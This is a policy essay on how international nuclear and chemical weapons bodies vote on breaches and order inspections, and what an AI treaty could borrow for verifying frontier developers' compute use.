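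The referral has changed little for inspectors. In November Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let inspectors enter it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

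Israel had prepared its attack for months, so the Board's finding should not be blamed for the war. Still, a government deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centres will notice that Iran's declared sites were bombed one day after the Board voted. An AI treaty should therefore make an attack on an inspected site a breach in its own right. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they still exchange lists of these sites every January.

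### Two ways out for great powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. Each has signed a voluntary-offer agreement, under which it lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect. The Agency chooses a small number of these, and the state can remove a facility from its list. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967 to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The offer spread some of the burden of inspection, but it left the American weapons programme outside the rules.

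The usual finding concerns material that a state was obliged to place under safeguards, so it cannot cover such a programme. At most, the Board could object to how one of the five treated material at a facility that state had offered for safeguards. A simple majority does not help with the programme itself, because there is no obligation for the majority to enforce. An AI treaty would have the same gap if it let the United States and China choose which data centres inspectors could see.

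A state can also escape consequences after the Board finds a breach. The Board's own penalties, such as ending nuclear assistance, matter little to a state with an advanced programme, so serious enforcement falls to the Security Council. The same five states hold vetoes there and can use them to protect their allies as well as themselves. The 2006 referral of Iran led to sanctions because Russia and China supported them. Both countries opposed the 2011 referral of Syria, and the Council took no action.

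In September 2026, just over a week after the IAEA's referral, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend a UN expert panel on Iran sanctions for a year. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). The sanctions themselves had returned in 2025 through a mechanism that no veto could stop. The Council discussed the referral on October 27, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers regarded it as largely symbolic.

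Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto so that members can question the states that cast it, though the Assembly cannot overturn the veto. At the resulting debate on October 1, China publicly defended its veto, blaming the deadlock on America's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and its strikes on Iran (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

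### Do findings follow alliances?

Critics have long accused the Board of taking sides. According to Mayhew, the Soviet Union complained in 1961 of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies, and Iran has made a similar argument since 2015 about the permanence of the designated seats. Russia, China and Iran said the 2026 referral risked politicising a technical matter.

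Some evidence supports them. Shortly before the 2006 referral, the American ambassador in New Delhi warned publicly that a nuclear cooperation deal with India might die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted for the referral. In 2004 the Board considered South Korea, an American ally whose scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium to as much as 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not declare a breach. Earlier that year it had declared Libya in breach, although Libya had also disclosed its own violations. Libya's programme was far larger and included a warhead design, so the comparison does not prove favouritism. But the lack of a defined standard made it easy for the Board to treat the two countries differently.

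But Russia and China voted to refer Iran in 2006, and nobody opposed the 2003 finding against North Korea. The findings have also rested on inspectors' reports, which a coalition of governments cannot easily invent. Alliances seem to have influenced which reports the Board acted on, and how quickly, more than they influenced the facts in them. If that is right, the main danger for an AI body is that a majority would not act on an unfavorable report about a powerful ally.

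The absence of a veto is still valuable. Russia and China could not prevent the Board from declaring Syria and Iran in breach, and other governments could cite those decisions when they restricted trade. It is much less certain that the same rule would work against the United States. Every state in the table was weaker than its main accusers, and a leading power with enough allies can win the vote. Many Board members rely on American military protection, and some of the usual abstainers might vote no if the United States were the accused.

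### What an AI body should copy and change

An AI treaty should copy the IAEA's rules that inspectors' reports must go to the deciding body, that a majority can declare a breach without any member having a veto, and that the finding can rest on inspectors being unable to verify compliance. The last rule may matter even more for AI than for uranium, because a hidden training run leaves no radioactive particles for inspectors to collect years later, and a developer can delete its records.

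The obligations should be the same for every party, and no party should be able to limit inspections to sites it volunteers. Seats for the leading AI powers are reasonable, because a body without them would lack expertise and influence, but each seat should carry one ordinary vote and depend on accepting full inspection. The treaty should define how leadership in AI is measured and require a new measurement every year or two, so that a new leader gets a seat without an amendment.

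The voting rule needs smaller changes. The accused state should not vote on its own case. Abstentions should still not be counted, but a finding should need support from at least a third of all members, so that a handful of states cannot pass one while everyone else abstains. Every counted decision in the table would have met that condition. After any report of a possible breach, the body should have to vote within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and publish its reasons. Members would then have to hold a recorded vote even on an unwelcome report about an ally.

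A finding of breach should trigger penalties under the AI treaty itself, without a further decision by the Security Council. Otherwise the United States or China could lose the vote on a breach and then veto the penalty.

None of this would apply to a leading power that stayed outside the treaty. The IAEA Board cannot find that India, Israel or Pakistan has broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because none of them has joined it. An AI body could publish what its staff learned about an outsider's chips and data centres, but it could not declare a breach of rules the outsider never accepted. It could still judge its own members if the treaty had come into force without the outsider. The IAEA's Statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so the Agency could have started work even if both superpowers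 had refused to join.

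## Letting a majority declare a breach: the chemical weapons organisation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids every party, including the United States, Russia and China, to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and requires each to destroy any it holds. Unlike the nuclear treaty, which recognises five weapon states, it gives no party a privileged status. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states, checks compliance. Its members can declare any one of them in breach, as they did with Syria in 2020, and no member has a veto. They have never tried to declare a great power in breach, although Ukraine accuses Russia of thousands of chemical attacks.

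The OPCW's rules are the same for all members, but it has not always applied them strictly. The United States and Russia declared the two largest stockpiles, and both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying them. The members had already decided, with only Iran voting against, to let both countries finish the work late, under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The leniency was reasonable because inspectors were watching the destruction, but it meant that the OPCW made no finding of noncompliance when two great powers plainly missed a legal deadline.

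### Two bodies that count votes differently

The full membership elects the Executive Council's 41 members by region for two-year terms, and each member has one vote. The Council usually works by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, but under the Convention it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, which is 28 votes.

All 193 members vote in the Conference of the States Parties. If they can't reach consensus, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours while talks continue. A measure then needs two thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so a measure passes if at least twice as many members vote for it as against it.

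The Council can tell a state to correct a problem by a set date and can recommend penalties. The Conference can then suspend the state's rights or recommend collective measures, and in grave cases it must inform the UN Security Council and General Assembly, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction.

### The Syrian case

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW later blamed government forces for further attacks, but in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. Britain and its allies then called a special session of the Conference in June 2018, where members voted to have the OPCW's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The decision needed 71 votes and passed by 82 to 24.

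In April 2020, the new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, affecting at least 106 people. On July 9, 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind these attacks, disclose anything else it still held, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The vote was 29–3 with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). Only Russia, China and Iran voted against (TRT World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to take action on Syria sarin attacks*). The decision would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained. Masterson's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* (2020) described it as the organisation's most formal finding of a violation so far.

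The Council also decided in advance that if the Director-General reported that Syria had missed the deadline, the Council would recommend action by the Conference. Syria's supporters therefore had no second chance to block the case in the Council. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had completed none of the three tasks, according to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). In that decision, dated April 21, 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. The vote was 87–15 with 34 abstentions, the German broadcaster DW reported. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) describes this as the OPCW's first suspension of a member's rights.

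Syria began cooperating only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities opened sites and records. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)). On July 9, 2026, six years after its finding, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors.

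Syria had not met the original conditions. Under the 2021 decision, it would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed every task. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that 19 of 26 disputed issues were still open in late June 2026. The previous November, the Conference had let the Council restore the rights based on progress. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) specifies that the November decision sets no precedent. The exception was fair to a new government that was cooperating, but a suspended AI power would still cite it and ask for its vote back before inspectors had finished. An AI treaty could leave less room for bargaining by restoring rights in stages, as inspectors confirm each step.

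### Did the OPCW exceed its mandate?

Russia has argued that the Convention lets the OPCW establish whether someone used chemical weapons, but that naming the culprit is a matter for the Security Council. On this view, members could not add the power to name culprits by a vote in 2018 and needed to amend the treaty. China's *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) also objected that some states had forced the 2018 decision through. According to a United Nations summary, Russia told the Security Council after the suspension that Western states had violated the Convention's norms and a long practice of consensus.

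The complaint about consensus is weak, because the Convention provides for a vote when consensus fails. The complaint about the mandate is more serious, because no article expressly allows the OPCW to name a perpetrator. Supporters of the decision rely on Article VIII, under which the Conference must take the necessary measures to ensure compliance. They can also point to an annex that requires investigators to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons used. The 2018 decision uses language taken from this annex. It is also hard to see how members could judge compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons if they were not allowed to ask who had used them.

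The supporters have the better argument, and later evidence from Syria strengthens it. Abdulghany noted that the new government's amended declaration, submitted in June 2026, confirmed the staff's long-held view that Assad's declaration had been incomplete. This makes the charge that the staff invented a case against Syria much harder to believe, though it does not prove who carried out each attack. Drafters of an AI treaty can avoid this dispute by stating from the start that inspectors may name the state and developer responsible for a violation.

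### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Russia sat on the Council from the OPCW's foundation until 2023, when it came last of four candidates for three Eastern European seats, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It has lost every year since:

| Election | Winners for Eastern Europe | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | Fewest of four candidates |
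| November 2024 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

The 2024 figures come from Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*. The 2025 figures come from TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* and, for Ukraine, Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). The latest come from Ukrinform's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї* (2026). The Convention reserves one of the region's five seats, "as a rule", for the country with the most significant chemical industry, but this did not keep Russia on the Council. On the IAEA Board, by contrast, Russia's advanced nuclear technology secures it a seat every year.

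An election defeat is a political judgement, not a finding of noncompliance. By November 2024 Ukraine had counted more than 4,600 Russian uses of chemical weapons, Babel reported. Two years later the count exceeded 14,000, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026). Many of the allegations involve CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the Convention bans as a method of warfare. International laboratories confirmed CS in samples from Ukraine (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026), but the results do not show who used it.

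In November 2026 the OPCW's staff published, at Ukraine's request, a 79-page Ukrainian investigation that blames Russian troops for one attack in 2024. The OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). This judgment supports Ukraine's method but is not an OPCW finding against Russia. Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia has its own accusations before the Council, including that Ukraine used the choking agent chloropicrin in January and April 2026 (Aleshin (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*).

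Thirty-five countries and the EU welcomed the Ukrainian report, and Ukraine has asked the OPCW to establish who is responsible for chemical use at the front. But neither the Council nor the Conference has voted on whether Russia broke the Convention, and no party appears to have proposed a formal finding. This is partly because the 2018 decision gave the staff a standing mandate to identify attackers only in Syria. Elsewhere, they can help a state identify attackers on its own territory if it asks.

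The number of votes required may also discourage Ukraine's supporters. Even if all 15 Council members from the Western and Eastern European groups voted against Russia, a finding would need 13 of the other 26 members, many of which prefer to stay out of the dispute. In the Conference, if the 46 states that backed Russia's candidacy opposed a finding, its supporters would need 92 votes. Poland won 117 in the same election, but a government takes much less risk by voting for Poland than by declaring Russia in breach.

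Tarabrin drew a different conclusion from the seat numbers, complaining after the 2026 election that a politically united bloc now holds more than a third of the Council and can change the Convention's provisions to suit itself (Telyashev 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). Any 14 members can block a decision of substance, but passing one takes more votes. Such a bloc would matter most if the accused were the United States, because its allies could protect it by abstaining.

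### How abstentions decide the result

The table applies four rules to actual votes in the IAEA and the OPCW. The number in brackets is how many votes the measure would have needed.

| Decision | For–against–abstaining | Majority of votes cast | Two thirds of votes cast | Majority of all members | Two thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board on Syria, 2011 | 17–6–11 | Passes (12) | Passes (16) | Fails (18) | Fails (24) |
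| IAEA Board on Iran, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Passes (12) | Passes (15) | Passes (18) | Fails (24) |
| OPCW Conference on naming culprits, 2018 | 82–24, abstentions not counted | Passes (54) | Passes (71) | Fails (97) | Fails (129) |
| OPCW Council on Syria, 2020 | 29–3–9 | Passes (17) | Passes (22) | Passes (21) | Passes (28) |
| OPCW Conference on Syria, 2021 | 87–15–34 | Passes (52) | Passes (68) | Fails (97) | Fails (129) |

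The IAEA Board decides by a majority of members present and voting. The OPCW Conference needs two-thirds of members present and voting, and the OPCW Council needs two-thirds of all its members. Under the Council's rule, the IAEA Board's 2025 finding against Iran would have fallen five votes short. Its 2011 finding against Syria lacked even a majority of the whole Board.

When a rule counts all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. When it counts only votes cast, an abstention makes the measure easier to pass. If a of N members abstain or stay away, two thirds of the votes cast is

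2(N − a) / 3,

so every three abstentions reduce the number of votes needed by two.

The voting rule determines what an accused state needs from other states. To stop the Council's decision in 2020, Syria's allies needed only two of the members that voted for it to abstain instead. To stop the suspension in 2021, they needed 44 votes against and had 15, so 29 of the 34 abstainers would have had to side openly with a government that had gassed its own people. A great power can obtain abstentions through quiet pressure, so it would prefer the Council's rule.

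Counting only votes cast weakens a decision's legitimacy. The 87 states that voted to suspend Syria were 45% of the membership, and 57 members did not vote at all, as FDD (2021), an American think tank, pointed out. A leading AI power would use such figures to contest a decision against it. Requiring support from at least a third of all members, as suggested above, would partly answer that objection, and all three OPCW decisions would have met this requirement.

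An AI treaty should also let any party take a case to the full conference if the council misses the deadline for deciding it. Under the Convention, the Conference can suspend a state on the Council's recommendation, so 14 Council members could block a penalty that most parties support.

### What a suspended state loses

Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents while its rights were suspended, and it still had to accept inspections and destroy its weapons. The Convention forbids members to expel a state, so a penalty cannot release the offender from its obligations. But L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called Syria's loss of its vote "largely symbolic". Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* observed at the time that stronger penalties from the Security Council were unlikely because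 Russia and China could veto them. A state that never joins has no vote to lose. Israel, for example, signed the Convention in 1993 but has not ratified it.

Russia's repeated candidacies suggest that even a great power values a seat, though four defeats have not led it to admit any violation. A suspended AI power would lose its say over future compute thresholds, which might matter more than a vote in The Hague. But it could also use that loss as a reason to withdraw, since the other parties could tighten its obligations without it. Its developers could also keep training models on the chips they already had. To put real pressure on it, the treaty would have to restrict something it buys from other parties. Even US developers rely on advanced chips made in Taiwan with machines that only one Dutch company can build.

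## Deciding who can order an inspection and who can refuse one

Members need evidence before they can vote on whether a leading AI power has broken a treaty, and most of it would be in data centres that the accused state controls. A right to inspect those sites does little good if that state or its friends can block the inspection. Drafters therefore have to decide who may request an inspection, who may stop it and, most importantly, what happens when the members cannot agree.

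### Three default rules

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any party | Any party | Either party |
| Which places | Any site under another party's control | Any area where a nuclear explosion may have occurred | Declared bases and facilities |
| Council's role | Can stop the inspection with three quarters of all members | Must approve the inspection with 30 of 51 votes | No council |
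| If too few members vote | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection | No vote needed |
| Earliest or latest arrival | At least 12 hours after the host receives notice | Within six days of the request | At least 32 hours after the host receives notice |
| Inspections so far | None | None, because the treaty is not in force | 328 |

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by another party to the treaty. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requesting state sends its evidence to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, and preparations begin. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Stopping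 it takes the votes of 31 of the Council's 41 members, and neither the requesting state nor the suspected one may vote. This is called reverse voting, because a measure goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. The Council can keep discussing the case as long as it doesn't delay the inspection team.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite default, since no inspection goes ahead unless the Council approves it. A request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on information that states have lawfully gathered with their own satellites and sensors. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. Approval takes "at least 30 affirmative votes", so 22 of the 51 members can prevent an inspection by abstaining. China had wanted a two-thirds majority and settled for 30 votes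 in late bargaining with the United States. The five nuclear powers were making deals with each other on significant parts of the treaty's verification rules in 1996, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

A test ban inspection needs the Council's approval to start, but once it has begun, it continues unless a majority of all Council members vote to end it. The team must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the Council then has 72 hours to hold that vote. An accused state with many cautious friends on the Council could probably prevent an inspection from starting, but would find it much harder to end one early.

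The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of 2010, usually called New START, limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. It gave each side "the right to conduct inspection activities" and created no body that could approve or reject them. A protocol allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other facilities. The inspectors named the site only after they had landed. The right covered only sites that the other side had declared, now or in the past, so neither country could use it to enter a suspected secret base. The quota also could not force a country to admit inspectors, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return after the pandemic.

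### A vote on one data centre

Suppose an AI treaty has a council of 41 members, and one of them requests an inspection of a data centre in a leading AI power, which also has a seat and 12 allies on the council. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected one votes, as in the chemical and test ban treaties. That leaves 12 members against the inspection and 27 others, many of whom would rather not quarrel with a leading power.

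| Rule | Votes needed | All 27 others support the inspection | 10 of the 27 abstain | What the leading power needs from the 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | Blocked | Blocked | Nothing |
| Majority of all members | 21 in favour | Goes ahead | Blocked | 7 abstentions |
| Same share as the test ban treaty | 25 in favour | Goes ahead | Blocked | 3 abstentions |
| Reverse voting | 31 against | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 19 votes against |

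A leading power could easily obtain three abstentions. Under reverse voting, the inspection would go ahead unless 19 governments outside the alliance declared within hours that the request was frivolous or abusive. Requiring a majority of votes cast would be a reasonable second choice, because the inspection would still pass by 17 to 12 with ten abstentions.

But reverse voting offers little protection against harassment. A rival could demand entry to a different laboratory every week, and the host would need 31 votes to stop each visit. Existing treaties partly address this. No party to the test ban has to accept two inspections at once, and the OPCW's Council can consider making a state pay the costs of an abusive request.

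Annual limits would do more, but limiting how many inspections a state must accept carries a risk. Under the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules for Europe and its neighbours, a state has to accept only three inspections a year, and governments have rushed to claim them each January. A leading AI power with a similar limit could invite its allies to use up the inspections with friendly visits. It would be safer to limit how many requests each party can make, and to reserve some inspections of each leading power's sites for its main rival.

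The best arrangement for AI probably combines two kinds of inspection. Each leading power could visit the other's declared data centres a fixed number of times a year without a vote. Any party could also request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, which would go ahead unless a vote blocked it.

### How the United States gave itself a right to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges every party to permit challenge inspections. A host may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not turn the inspectors away. The United States ratified the Convention in 1997. The implementing law that Congress passed the following year, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, nevertheless allows the President to deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests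 of the United States".

A site's owner can also refuse consent. For a challenge inspection, the government must then obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the law. A state that requests an inspection because it lacks proof may not have enough evidence for a warrant. The U.S. Code also forbids inspectors to send any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory, and it denies them access to research data unless the Convention requires it. No court can review a President's objection to an individual inspector.

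Some of these provisions are easier to defend than others. The Convention's annex on verification lets a host take account of its constitutional rules on searches, so some kind of warrant is legitimate. The ban on exporting samples is harder to justify, because the same annex allows inspectors to send samples to any laboratory the OPCW has approved. The samples could be tested at approved American laboratories, but other states would then have to trust a laboratory in the country under suspicion. The president's power to refuse an inspection has no basis in the Convention. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty.

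American critics of the law warned that other countries would copy it. There is little evidence of how other parties responded, and none has requested a challenge inspection in the United States, so the President's power remains untested.

A similar law would do more damage to an AI treaty, because an exclusion for research data could cover nearly everything a frontier developer does. The treaty should require each state to pass the necessary search powers before its membership takes effect. Those could include warrants with a lower standard of proof, which American law already provides for routine chemical inspections. The treaty should also treat any refusal on national security grounds as sufficient reason to find a state noncompliant.

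Equal inspection rights can also become unequal when some parties neglect to prepare for inspections. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that 51 of the 193 parties had never designated points of entry for inspectors. Another 107 had no radio frequencies on record for inspection teams, and about a quarter had not arranged the two-year visas that the Convention requires. Without those visas, a team with a legal right to arrive within hours could spend days waiting for permission to enter.

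Some states are also better than others at finding something worth inspecting. The United States and China can watch each other's construction sites by satellite, while most countries would depend on what the treaty's staff told them. An AI inspectorate should therefore share its data on chips and electricity use with every party, as the test ban organisation shares its monitoring data.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

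The OPCW stated in July 2025 that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. This still appears true in December 2026, although a dispute this year seemed to warrant one.

In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. They said the poison was epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Germany (2026) told the Council that the death revealed a second, undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme, which would mean there was at least one laboratory for inspectors to look for.

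The five countries chose a milder procedure, in which a state asks the Council to obtain an explanation from another party within ten days. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that they filed their request on March 5, Russia replied on March 13, and France wrote to the organisation again in May. Britain had been even more cautious after an earlier attempt on Navalny's life. In 2021, with the support of 44 countries, it put its questions directly to Russia (Meier and Kelle, 2021).

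One reason for this caution is that an inspection might find nothing. In Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, said that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the toxin and that its staff could easily remove any traces before inspectors arrived. Russia could then have presented a clean report as proof of innocence. A request also exposes some of the intelligence behind it and invites the accused to demand an inspection in return.

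States have also usually had alternatives to challenge inspections. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) observed that governments have hesitated to use these inspections and relied on improvised missions in Syria. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described a request against that country as unprecedented, even after a chemical attack in Douma had killed about 43 people. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Britain, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine, but such missions are of little use against a government that does not want them. FDD (2026) urged the United States and its partners to push for an OPCW investigation inside Russia, but none has followed.

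A kinder explanation is that the threat of an inspection makes private talks succeed. Robert Mathews, writing about the Convention's first review conference in 2003, noted an American statement that consultations had settled many concerns, "often with great success". This explanation is hard to check, because a threat that works produces no inspections. It also cannot explain the Navalny case, where Russia's answers satisfied nobody who had asked the questions.

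The contrast with New START suggests that states use inspection rights more readily when a visit is not an accusation. American and Russian inspectors made their 328 visits during years of bad relations, and continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. If an AI treaty's inspectors visited the leading developers every month or two, an extra visit would attract little attention, and the treaty would depend less on a government's willingness to accuse a superpower of cheating.

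### Protecting secrets during an inspection

The usual answer to fears of espionage is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors can see but must still help them establish the facts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present, and it can ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings instead of touring the whole site. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance another way. The requesting state may propose an observer, who can come from a third country, and the host may refuse. The final report must record any such refusal and assess how much access the host gave.

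Great powers have accepted this kind of arrangement for their most sensitive weapons. New START allowed the host to cover its warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way without learning what the chips were computing.

Managed access works better for a model's weights, the parameters produced by training, than for training methods. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes. An inspector cannot memorise that much data, and a host can prevent copying by banning outside devices and keeping the inspectors' equipment when they leave. But a valuable training method may fit into a few sentences, which an inspector could read and remember for years.

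Covering the screens would protect the method but could hide a violation. Inspectors at a chemical plant can often sample the pipes without looking at the computers, but in a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence. The inspectors' questions would have to be narrow, such as whether any training run had exceeded the compute threshold, and they would need a technical way to check the answer without reading the developer's code.

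Speed matters for the same reason. The Convention gives a host up to 108 hours after the team lands to let it into the site, so a host could have five days to prepare, counting the minimum notice. A developer could not easily hide 10,000 chips in that time, but it could delete its training records in minutes. The Convention addresses the removal of physical evidence by making the host record vehicles leaving the site, starting within 12 hours of the team's arrival. An AI treaty would need developers to keep sealed copies of their records at all times, because a duty that began when an inspection was requested would come too late.

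Some disputes over access will remain. The test ban treaty forbids a host to conceal a violation by invoking its right to protect secrets, but inspectors may not be able to tell whether it is doing so. The IAEA's standard of proof would help, because a host that withheld too much would risk a finding of noncompliance.

### Inspections when a leading power stays out

No party could demand an inspection inside a state that had not joined. The parties could inspect every data centre on their own territory, whoever owned it, because the Convention's model covers any place under a party's jurisdiction or control. If the European Union's members joined and the United States did not, inspectors could enter American companies' data centres in Ireland or Sweden but not those in Virginia or Texas. An American developer could then avoid inspection of its largest training runs by moving them to the United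 States.

To monitor work inside a country that stayed out of the treaty, the parties would have to rely on satellites, published information and whistleblowers, or make inspections a condition of selling it equipment. Staying out would also limit that country's own monitoring. If China joined and the United States did not, American intelligence agencies could still watch Chinese data centres from outside, but the American government would have no right to request an inspection of one.

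## Inspecting every frontier developer by the same methods

Inspectors in a data centre need to know where a developer's chips are, what the chips have been running, how many operations each training run used, and which tests the finished model passed. They can't learn much of this by looking, because a rack of chips training a prohibited model looks like one answering customers' questions. Most proposals therefore begin with a declaration by the developer and give inspectors ways to catch a false one.

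### Turning a claim into something checkable

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors confirm that the developer did the work it declared, that the declared models, data and code comply with the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that the developer has no hidden data centres. A cheating developer needs to evade only one check, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

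Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 90 days, the chips can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer says it used 1.2 × 10²⁵ of these for a training run and 1.0 × 10²⁵ to serve customers, and that the chips otherwise stood idle. Idle chips draw much less power, so inspectors can test that last claim with electricity meters. To test the training claim, they can repeat random segments of the run on their own chips and compare the results. They can also rerun the safety tests on the finished model.

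These checks have margins of error. Dean and Larsen argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that strong auditing could limit the error in companies' compute reports to about 6%, even if the companies tried to cheat. In this example, 6% is 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. A developer with ten times as many chips could hide ten times as much, so allowing every developer the same percentage favours the country with more chips. The treaty should set the permitted error as a number of operations, which would require more precise monitoring of the largest developers.

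### Three approaches and six layers

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper published by Chinese and Western researchers on November 24, 2026, discusses three complementary ways the two leading AI powers could check each other. Broadly, what it calls oversight-based verification relies on people examining a developer's work, proof-based verification on technical proof that a computation happened as claimed, and infrastructure-based verification on monitoring chips and data centres. The paper concludes that the methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

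The paper also draws on past cooperation. The history of nuclear testing shows why joint work should start early. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, the only kind that required intrusive verification, according to War on the Rocks. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and two long-delayed treaties limiting underground tests came into force two years later. American and Chinese engineers could likewise test sensors in each other's data centres before their governments agree on any limit.

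Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Access it needs | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, model and data that a chip ran | Chips whose features both sides trust | Versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Devices in the data centre, and any encryption keys | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
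| Analog sensors | Undeclared work, from power use and other physical signals | Sensors in the data centre, and separate trusted chips to repeat computations | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Regular contact with staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews | The same, through admissions or inconsistent answers | Staff, and an agreed list of topics | Could start soon |
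| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | No cooperation | Already in use |

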